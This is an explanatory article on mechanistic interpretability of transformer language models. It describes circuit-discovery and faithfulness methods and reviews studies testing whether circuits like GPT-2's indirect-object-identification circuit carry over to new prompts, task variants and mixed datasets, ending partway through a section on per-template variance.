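# When circuit findings in language models carry over to new prompts, new data and new model versions

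## What a circuit finding claims, and what it would mean for it to carry over

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts its weights, often billions of them, until the predictions are good, but nobody specifies what computation the weights should carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what that computation is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. One of the main things these researchers study is the circuit, a small subset of a model's parts and connections that, according to the researchers who found it, produces one particular behaviour, such as naming a capital city or continuing a repeated phrase.

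Researchers usually find a circuit by running one version of one model on a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, mostly generated from templates. They may then want to conclude that the same circuit handles the behaviour in ordinary text, that it remains after further training, or that a larger model contains something like it. Whether any of these conclusions follows depends on what the researchers originally claimed, which is less obvious than it seems.

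### The transformer as a graph

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

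Each of these components takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. A logit is a raw score, which a further step turns into a probability.

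Because the components' outputs are added together, the input to a late component is a sum with one term for the original token and one for each earlier component. An MLP block in layer 5 therefore receives a separate contribution from a head in layer 2, even though two layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues multiply the weights along such a route and treat the product as a direct connection.

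If every component is a node and every such contribution is an edge, the model is a directed graph *G*. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test case, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. Its graph has about 32,000 edges, so many because each head takes three separate inputs (its query, key and value). A circuit *C* is a subgraph of *G*. Some studies use smaller nodes, such as single neurons, and get different circuits for that reason alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats "circuit" as an operational term: what it refers to depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures success.

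### How researchers find one

Researchers begin with a behaviour that the model shows reliably and a set of prompts that bring it out. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, use the prompt "The capital city of France is". Each of these clean prompts needs a second version, usually called the corrupted prompt, that differs only in the respect under study. Here the corrupted prompt asks about Italy. Researchers also need a metric, commonly the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

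The choice of partner prompt affects which components end up in the circuit. Both prompts here contain the words "capital city", so a component that only detects that the sentence asks for a capital has much the same output on both. Swapping its output between the runs changes little, so it is left out of the circuit. The resulting circuit is for choosing Paris over Rome, given that the answer is a capital. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the altered input largely defines the task.

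The basic experiment is activation patching. The researchers run the model on both prompts and store every component's output. Then they run the clean prompt again and replace one component's output with the stored value from the altered run. If the logit difference falls sharply, the model needed that component. They can also restore one clean value in an altered run to see whether that component is enough to bring "Paris" back. To test an edge, they change only what one component passes to one other component and leave the first component's other contributions unchanged.

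Doing this by hand for 32,000 edges is hopeless. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated it with an algorithm called ACDC, which works by pruning:

1. Start with the full graph, and visit the nodes from the output back towards the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time and replace the value on the edge with its value from the altered prompt.
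3. Measure how much further the output distribution moves from the full model's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
4. If the increase is smaller than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already found. That is a good result, but the circuit ACDC finds can depend on how it is run. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which visiting the edges in a different order changed the outcome, and a different threshold τ gives a circuit of a different size.

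ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge, which is too slow for large models. Gradient methods estimate all the edges together. The gradient of the metric at a component's input is the rate at which the metric changes when that input moves a little, so the effect of patching the edge from *u* to *v* is roughly

score(*u* → *v*) = (output of *u* on the altered prompt − output of *u* on the clean prompt) · (gradient of the metric at the input of *v*).

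This is a linear approximation. It fails where the metric is flat near the clean prompt, because the gradient there is close to zero even though a full swap might change the answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) to address this. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the altered and clean inputs, so it picks up slopes that the gradient at the clean prompt alone would miss.

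The procedure then averages each edge's scores over all the prompts and takes the top-ranked edges as the circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that this averaging assumes, without testing, that the model processes every prompt in the set the same way. The procedure returns a single circuit even if the model processes some prompts differently.

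### Faithfulness

Having chosen the edges, researchers test whether they are enough. They ablate everything outside the circuit, which means replacing it with something uninformative, and compare what is left with the full model. The usual score, in the form that both Mueller and colleagues and Rai and colleagues use, is

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m* is the metric, *G* the full model, *C* the circuit on its own and ∅ the empty circuit, with every component ablated. Suppose the full model gives "Paris" a logit 3 points above "Rome", so that *m*(*G*) = 3. With every component patched from the Italian prompt, the model answers as if the question were about Italy, and *m*(∅) = −2. If the circuit alone reaches a difference of 2, then *f* = (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8.

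The score can exceed 1 because some components push against the right answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which describes the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right person's name, reports a group of heads that lower the model's confidence in that name. A circuit that leaves out such heads may reach 3.5 where the full model reaches 3, for a score of 1.1. The score falls below 0 if a circuit does worse than the empty one.

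Mueller and colleagues say that whether a score of 1.1 is better than 1 depends on the aim, so they split the score into two measures. Someone looking for the parts that help performance can count the excess as a gain. Someone who wants the whole algorithm, including the unhelpful parts, has to count it as an error of 0.1. The second reading seems right for questions about safety, since a component that suppresses an output may be what one needs to know about.

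The score also depends on the kind of ablation. Zero ablation replaces an output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with its value on another prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven well-known studies and found no two alike. They also give the example of a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known because researchers compiled it from a program instead of training it. At each position it outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. That edge looks dispensable under resample ablation, which leaves the information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. The two methods therefore give different circuits, each correct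 for a slightly different task.

A high average can also hide a poor fit. A circuit that scores 1.6 on half of the prompts and 0.2 on the other half averages 0.9 but describes neither half well. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size, returned by the same discovery method for the same task, and finds that a worse circuit can have a higher faithfulness score than a better one. Faithfulness is still the best shared measure the field has, but small differences in it mean little.

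A circuit finding has roughly this form: in this model, on prompts of this kind with these partner prompts, under this ablation and this metric, these edges alone recover a fraction *f* of the behaviour. A new setting might change any of these conditions.

### Components, roles and algorithms

Besides listing a circuit's edges, researchers usually also describe what each component does and what procedure the components carry out together. These descriptions can carry over to a new setting even if the edges are different there.

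Take the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models with two layers. Given a text that mentions "Mr Dursley" and later breaks off at "Mr D", the model continues with "urs". A finding about this circuit can persist at three levels:

- The same components: head 3 in layer 1 and head 7 in layer 2, say, do the work.
- The same division of roles: one head records at each position which token came just before, and a later head uses that record to find the token that followed the earlier "D" and raises its logit.
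- The same algorithm: find the previous occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it.

Swapping heads 3 and 8 of layer 1, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes, because the outputs of the heads in a layer are added together. The swap makes the claim about head 3 false but doesn't affect the claims about roles and algorithm. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, observes that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so two training runs of one architecture on the same data have no reason to put the same function in the same numbered head. Trott's minimal standard for calling two circuits the same is that their components meet the same functional definition, wherever they are in the network. Circuits may also correspond in their depth in the network, in how their components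 connect, in when they form during training, or in the region of weight space they occupy.

The algorithm can also stay the same when roles are divided differently among the heads. In the GPT-2 name circuit, some heads detect a repeated name directly and others detect it through induction, but a model with only one of these kinds could still follow the same overall procedure. Further training might also keep the components but change the algorithm, if it left every edge of the circuit in place and changed what one of the heads attends to.

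That last possibility limits what we can conclude from edge overlap (Jaccard similarity), the most common measure of structural similarity. Edge overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, so two circuits of 100 edges with 60 in common have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. If each circuit were a random 5% of the edges, the expected overlap would be about 0.03, but chance is too weak a baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) computed the same ratio for sets of components, over six tasks and five models. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while circuits for the same task from EAP-IG and another attribution method overlapped by only 0.23. An overlap of 0.5 between an old circuit and a new one could therefore reflect the shared method more than any shared mechanism.

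### What can change

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial weights and training data, and notes that the definition could also include the prompts. Varying these gives six kinds of change under which a finding may need to hold.

| Change | What stays fixed | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Weights and task | Wording, length, order or subject matter |
| Input distribution | Weights | Text from actual use in place of the researchers' templates |
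| Training stage | Architecture and training run | Weights at an earlier or later checkpoint (a saved version of the model) |
| Post-training | Architecture and starting weights | Weights after fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning |
| Separately trained model | Often architecture and data | Random initial weights, and sometimes the data or architecture too |
| Scale | At most the general design and data | Number and size of layers and heads |

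If the weights stay fixed, the components stay the same, and new prompts can only change which of them matter. Further training alters what the components compute, but "head 3 in layer 1" still refers to a definite part whose changes can be traced. That head has no particular counterpart in a separately trained or larger model, so only roles and algorithms can be compared. Deployment tends to combine several of these changes, as when a company updates a model in the same month that its users start making new kinds of requests. Causal-inference theory uses the term "transportability" for the study of which assumptions would justify carrying a finding over to a new setting.

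Researchers can check a finding in a new setting by running the old circuit there and computing *f* again, or by repeating the discovery from scratch and comparing the two circuits. These checks can disagree. If a model has two routes to the same output, a new search may find the other route and return a circuit with few of the old edges, even though the old circuit still scores well. A high score for the old circuit shows that its edges still suffice under that ablation, but not that each head still plays the role the original study attributed to it. Researchers have to examine the heads again to learn that.

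## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 on reworded and unusual prompts

Researchers studying whether a circuit carries over to new prompts have most often started with the one that lets GPT-2 small complete a sentence with the right person's name. Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced this circuit largely by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The first tests of it on unusual prompts date from 2022 to 2024. Later studies built on those tests, and some follow the same behaviour through pretraining.

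### The task and the circuit

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Every prompt introduces two people, then repeats one as the subject of the final clause. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random first names, places and objects, with the two names in either order. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

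They propose that the circuit carries out a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The circuit has 26 attention heads of seven types. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Type | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | The word after the first "John" | Copy "John" onto that word |
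| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The second "John" | Signal the same repeat by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
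| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | The final "to" | Do the name movers' job when those are ablated |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | The final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

The S-inhibition heads link the detection of the repeat to the choice of a name. Their output carries two signals about the subject, one for its position in the sentence and one for the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from prompts with the names swapped or replaced, and found that the logit difference came to roughly

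2.31 × *p* + 0.99 × *t*,

where *p* is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other name. The variable *t* works the same way for the name signal, with 0 for an unrelated name. Inverting both made the model prefer "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position has more than twice the weight of the name.

To test the circuit, they ablated every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average on prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". These averages reflect the template's grammar but no repeated name. They also replaced the output of each head in the circuit with its average at every token except the position listed in the table. They left the MLP blocks intact. With these replacements, the model kept 87% of its original logit difference.

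Wang and colleagues knew that this number did not show the circuit was complete. Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated, and a circuit without any backup heads would have scored about as well. They therefore tested whether the circuit and the full model still behaved alike after both lost the same heads. They did when the heads were chosen at random or removed one whole type at a time. But the circuit was incomplete even on the prompts used to find it. A search for the worst combinations found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference.

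### When both names repeat

Step 2 of the algorithm drops repeated names, so it should leave nothing to output if both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the introduction of the two people and the act of giving. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model incorrectly preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase in errors.

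The drop supports the claim that GPT-2 relies on detecting repeats. But the model still ranked the right name higher in about three cases out of four, even though the algorithm gives no answer on these prompts. A post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm...*, reports a smaller effect when the second "Mary" is mentioned only incidentally. Over 128 matched pairs of prompts, the repeat lowered the logit difference by 0.23 on average and accuracy from 95.4% to 94.5%. GPT-2 evidently does not rule out a name merely because it occurs twice, and where the repeat appears seems to matter.

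Nainani and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on two such variants, DoubleIO and TripleIO, in which the indirect object appears two and three times. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.895 on the original prompts, 1.285 on DoubleIO and 2.586 on TripleIO. Because the names are random, a fully ablated model should have no average preference between them, so the score is roughly the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. If the model's difference on DoubleIO were 1.23, as in the earlier test, the circuit's would be about 1.58. On TripleIO, the circuit favoured the right name more than two and a half times as strongly as the model did.

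It is odd that a part of the model should do better than the whole, and odder still on prompts where the part's supposed algorithm fails. Nainani and colleagues traced the effect to the ablation:

1. In the full model, the duplicate-token and induction heads work at every position. On a DoubleIO prompt they signal a repeat at the second "Mary" as well as at the second "John".
2. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to both places. The name movers receive signals against both names, and the preference for "Mary" shrinks.
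3. The circuit keeps the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John". At the second "Mary", the ablation replaces their outputs with averages from prompts in which no name repeats.
4. The repeated subject is now the only repeat that the S-inhibition heads can pick up. They turn the name movers away from "John" alone, and "Mary" wins easily.

They call this S2 hacking, because S2 is the usual label for the subject's second occurrence. In effect, the ablation turns a DoubleIO prompt back into an ordinary IOI prompt. It doesn't have this effect on the original prompts, because the subject is already the only name that repeats.

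Using the circuit to predict GPT-2's behaviour on DoubleIO would greatly overestimate how strongly the model prefers the right name. A high score on these prompts is therefore no evidence that the model solves them the way the circuit does.

Nainani and colleagues then looked for a new circuit on each variant. Both new circuits contained every component of the original and added only edges from the extra name tokens. The edge overlap with the original was 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. The shared components are hard to attribute to chance or a common method, since the circuits Li and Subramani compared across tasks overlapped by only 0.56.

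Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is true of the components and largely true of their roles, since the heads that detect a repeated "John" also detect a repeated "Mary". But the three-step algorithm did not carry over. The new edges restore the competing signal that the ablation had removed, and GPT-2 must then output one of two repeated names, a case step 2 does not cover. The additive formula for the S-inhibition signals suggests a better description, in which evidence against each name adds up and GPT-2 outputs the less suppressed name. On ordinary IOI prompts, this would be indistinguishable from dropping the repeated name.

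### How the ablation changes the score

S2 hacking depends on an unusual prompt, but even on the original prompts, the circuit's score changes with the ablation method. Miller and colleagues list six choices that any ablation test of a circuit involves, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what values to replace them with, and at which tokens to do so. They varied several of these choices for the IOI circuit.

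Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores. The test closest to the original claim used both the specified edges and the specified positions, and its median score was well over 100%. Ablating with values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score when the test ablated heads, but made no statistically significant difference when it ablated edges. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score. Miller and colleagues point out that scores above 100% or below 0% would have given Wang and colleagues much less confidence in their circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

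The score even depends on how many prompts go into each average. The original test used about seven prompts per template, and the score rises steadily with more. In a post on their results, Miller and colleagues write that about four prompts are enough to reproduce the 87%. They guess that an average over so few prompts still contains information about particular names, which pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, while a larger sample removes that information cleanly. If so, the 13% shortfall comes partly from noise in the test as well as from missing heads.

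The circuit's score, which is its logit difference as a percentage of the model's, also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages (75% and 200%) gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. On the same circuit, Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages, and scores on single prompts varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit also did better on prompts that name the subject first. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, later found that GPT-2's circuits for individual IOI prompts fall into groups that depend on the order of the names.

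These choices also affect which heads a search finds. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) tests prompts altered by symmetric token replacement instead of with three unrelated names. All four induction heads then drop out of the 26 highest-ranked heads, including head 5.5, which ranks second with the original design. These heads contribute almost entirely through interactions with other heads, and symmetric replacement hides that contribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varies several search settings at once, including the type of resampling and the pruning rule, and gets many different IOI circuits from the same model, GPT-2 small.

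Each ablation defines a slightly different task, so these results don't show that one setting is right and the others wrong. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit is meant to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over IOI-like prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, because every such prompt calls for one, and so isolates the choice between the two names.

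This complicates tests of transfer, because scores on old and new prompts are comparable only if the ablation stays the same, yet the same ablation can have a different effect on new prompts. The three-name averages are a fairly neutral replacement on IOI prompts, but on DoubleIO prompts they remove the signal that makes the task hard.

### Failures on ordinary prompts

An average can also hide failures on the original type of prompt. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures by measuring circuits' worst-case performance. They tested the IOI circuit, the greater-than circuit for completing years, and a docstring circuit from a small attention-only model. The docstring circuit predicts which of a Python function's parameters should come next in its docstring, the descriptive note inside the code.

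For each task, they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 altered prompts and combined them into one million pairs. In each pair, everything outside the circuit took its value from the altered prompt. They computed the KL divergence between the model's full output distribution and the circuit's. They also repeated the test with closely matched pairs, such as IOI prompts that differ only in the names.

| Circuit | Mean, any pair | Maximum, any pair | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
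|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

If a model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that answer a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean a probability of about 0.015%.

The figures for any pair come from a harsh test. The altered prompt may mention a different place and object, in which case parts of the model outside the circuit process a scene that contradicts the clean prompt. On the worst pair, the model continued a sentence about Tiffany and Sean with "Tiffany", while the circuit's top choice was "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the design by arguing that the published explanation does not depend on the place or the object. The design is a fair test of the explanation, but matched pairs are closer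 to what Wang and colleagues measured.

The IOI circuit also fails on some matched pairs. In one of the worst prompts, Brandon and Rachel enjoy themselves at the garden, and the prompt ends with "Rachel gave a kiss to". GPT-2 continues with "Brandon", but the circuit continues with "Rachel". In all ten of the worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list for matched pairs, GPT-2 gives the correct name and the circuit repeats the subject.

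They noticed that romantic objects are common among the failures and suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Seven of those ten prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, two of the eight objects in the dataset. Grouping the million unmatched pairs by object showed the same tendency. But all ten prompts also come from a single template, in which two people "had a lot of fun" somewhere, so the wording may contribute as much as the object. We also can't tell from this test how the circuit would do on objects outside the dataset.

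The greater-than circuit is much more robust. Even on its ten worst unmatched pairs, it gave the highest probability to the same year as the full model. Those pairs are the worst because their clean and altered prompts lead to output distributions that are about as different as they can be. After a clean prompt with the year 1694, only 95 to 99 are valid, while an altered prompt ending in 01 allows almost any number. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst unmatched pairs share one altered prompt, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though that word was not in the clean prompt, so the circuit must be missing some influential component.

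Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the prompts on which GPT-2 picks the wrong name. These make up only 884 in 100,000, so they barely affect an average. In their version of the mean-ablation test, the IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. The test allows only two answers, so the circuit chose the right name on the rest, again doing better than the model, this time on ordinary prompts.

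Zhang and colleagues searched for heads that would make the circuit reproduce the model's errors if they were restored. They added 63 combinations of head and position. On new prompts, this raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure raised the share to 41.3% at most, so the gain did not come simply from making the circuit larger.

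Part of the missing computation involves the object. For the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from the word "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. When they also held the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore influences which name GPT-2 suppresses, often through heads already in the original circuit. This plausibly explains how kisses and necklaces lead to failures, but the experiment does not identify which property of an object matters.

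## Circuits tested on other versions of the same task

The tests on GPT-2's name circuit covered one task in one small model, and researchers had chosen several of the unusual prompts because they expected the circuit to have trouble with them. Rai and colleagues tested more systematically, writing 32 task variants that keep the rule for the right answer but change the wording, length, order or subject matter. They searched for a separate circuit on each variant, then ran the circuits on prompts from the other variants.

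The variants belong to four tasks:

- Name completion (IOI), with 7 variants. Some have three people instead of two, use the passive voice, or replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".
- Entity binding, with 17 variants. A prompt says which object is in which box, then breaks off after words such as "Box D contains the", and the model must name the object. The variants change the length of the list, the position of the right answer in it, the punctuation or the way boxes are labelled.
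- Addition, with 5 variants, such as "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40?"
- Sequence completion, with 3 variants. The model must continue a repeated list of names, and the variants differ in how far back it has to look to identify the pattern.

The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GPT-2 is too inaccurate at entity binding for its circuit to be very informative, and only Llama is accurate enough at addition.

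### The transfer test

For each variant, Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges and measured faithfulness on 200 further prompts. They compared two variants only if these differed in a single respect, so that they could attribute a failure to that change. The shortfall in carrying a circuit from variant *i* to variant *j* is

Δ(*i* → *j*) = *f*(circuit *j* on prompts *j*) − *f*(circuit *i* on prompts *j*).

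Both terms use the same prompts, so a variant on which every circuit scores badly doesn't count as a failure of transfer.

A circuit's score would change slightly if it were tested on a different 200 prompts. To estimate by how much, they drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts, scored the variant's own circuit on both and recorded the difference, repeating this 2,000 times. The variant's noise floor is the 95th percentile of these differences, and the median floor across variants was 0.056. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors.

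| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer in both directions. But 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Sequence completion had no failures.

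Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs in the last column as their strongest evidence that a model handles two variants by different mechanisms. In all three models, these include the pairing of prompts that use ordinary names with prompts that use letters ("Person X" and "Person Y"). In GPT-2, the names circuit scores 0.56 on the letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On the name prompts, the letter circuit scores 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit. Other cases are marginal, such as an entity-binding pair that qualifies with a shortfall of 0.059 against a floor of 0.053.

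The floor is probably too low, because it accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit. When Rai and colleagues searched for circuits on two separate halves of one variant's prompts, the edge overlap was only 0.58, slightly above the median of 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways. The median for pairs that fail both ways was 0.45. Some marginal failures may therefore be due to which prompts happened to be used in the search.

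### What one-way transfer can mean

The clearest one-way case comes from Qwen, on lists of eight objects. The variants differ only in the requested object's position, counted from the start of the list.

| Object asked about | First-object circuit | Eighth-object circuit | That position's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 2nd | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 3rd | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
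| 4th | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5th | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 6th | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7th | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 8th | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

On prompts about the eighth object, the first-object circuit scores 0.27, while the eighth-object circuit scores 0.93. (Rai and colleagues' main text gives 0.93 as the first-object circuit's score on its own prompts, but their full results give 0.80.) The eighth-object circuit shows no such shortfall on prompts about the first object. The first-object circuit also does fairly well on prompts about objects up to the seventh, then drops sharply at the eighth, so handling the end of the list seems to require something that the other positions don't.

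Rai and colleagues offer two explanations for one-way transfer. The eighth-object circuit may contain the whole first-object mechanism plus whatever the last position requires, or the two mechanisms may be distinct but share enough edges for one circuit to work on the other's prompts.

A poor search result on one variant could explain some of the one-way pairs. Qwen's circuit for lists of three objects scores only 0.41 on its own prompts, while the circuits for every other list length score at least 0.82 on those same prompts. The three-object circuit also falls well short on all the other lengths. The resulting six one-way pairs are better evidence of a weak circuit than of how Qwen handles three objects.

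The test also ignores overshoot. Qwen's circuit for eight objects scores 1.98 on lists of two, nearly double the full model's effect. This counts as a successful transfer because it isn't a shortfall, even though it is a poor match to the model. The low noise floor, meanwhile, makes the test strict about small shortfalls. The exact split between 43 and 86 therefore deserves little weight, though a drop to 0.27 is too large for either problem to explain.

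### One circuit for two tasks

To see whether faithfulness would reveal a circuit that blends two mechanisms, Rai and colleagues combined prompts from two tasks whose circuits clearly differ and ran the usual search on the mixture. These are the scores for addition and entity binding in Llama:

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
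| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit is useless for entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit is nearly useless for addition. The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, because the search put parts of both mechanisms into one graph. About 28% of its edges appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

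High faithfulness on a varied dataset is no evidence that the model uses a single mechanism throughout, because faithfulness measures only whether the chosen edges are enough to reproduce the model's behavior. A graph that contains one set of edges for addition and another for entity binding is enough for both tasks, even if no prompt uses all of it. The size limit leaves plenty of room for separate sets, since 5% of GPT-2's edges is about 1,600, while ACDC's circuit for the Greater-Than task had 68.

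The mixture need not be balanced. In GPT-2, a circuit found on a mixture of 30% name completion and 70% sequence completion still reached 88% of the name circuit's score. Ablating each edge directly, instead of estimating its effect from gradients, produced the same pattern on that pair of tasks. An older method that uses a single gradient produced the pattern in seven of nine pairs. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it was in effect a circuit for addition only.

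Li and Subramani ablated circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's. This need not conflict with the results above, because many tasks can depend on the same MLP blocks without those blocks being enough for any of them. But it makes a drop in accuracy after ablating an old circuit on new prompts weak evidence of transfer, since ablating an unrelated circuit might reduce accuracy just as much.

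### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues' remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, sorts the prompts into groups and then searches for a circuit in each. Their version of the sorting works as follows:

1. Compute every edge's attribution score separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these sets to 20 numbers per prompt, and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar patterns.
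4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

Given mixtures of different tasks without task labels, the algorithm formed groups that each contained prompts from a single task, in all three models. It also separated the variants in the seven pairs where circuits fail to transfer in either direction. In four of those pairs, the groups' circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth showed the same pattern more weakly. Random groups of the same size produced a boundary in two of the seven.

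For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. To separate variants within a task, Rai and colleagues also had to tell the algorithm how many variants there were, because the automatic rule typically split two or three variants into about ten groups. A researcher with an unlabelled dataset wouldn't know that number.

Circuits from separate groups don't always have different functions. In Llama, "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" fall into separate groups and their circuits have an edge overlap of only 0.35, yet each circuit scores at least 0.90 on the other's prompts. Rai and colleagues present the groups as hypotheses to test and leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group. In deployment, someone would have to decide which circuit, if any, describes an incoming request.

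### Can one circuit cover every template?

Wu, Tonin and Cevher draw a more pessimistic conclusion in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026). For each task, they searched for a separate circuit on each of 1,000 prompts, in GPT-2 small and a similar-sized model, Pythia-160M. The tasks were name completion, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, in which the model must follow "The book on the table" with a singular verb. In every case the circuits differed by template. On subject–verb agreement, GPT-2's circuits fell into two groups that shared almost no edges.

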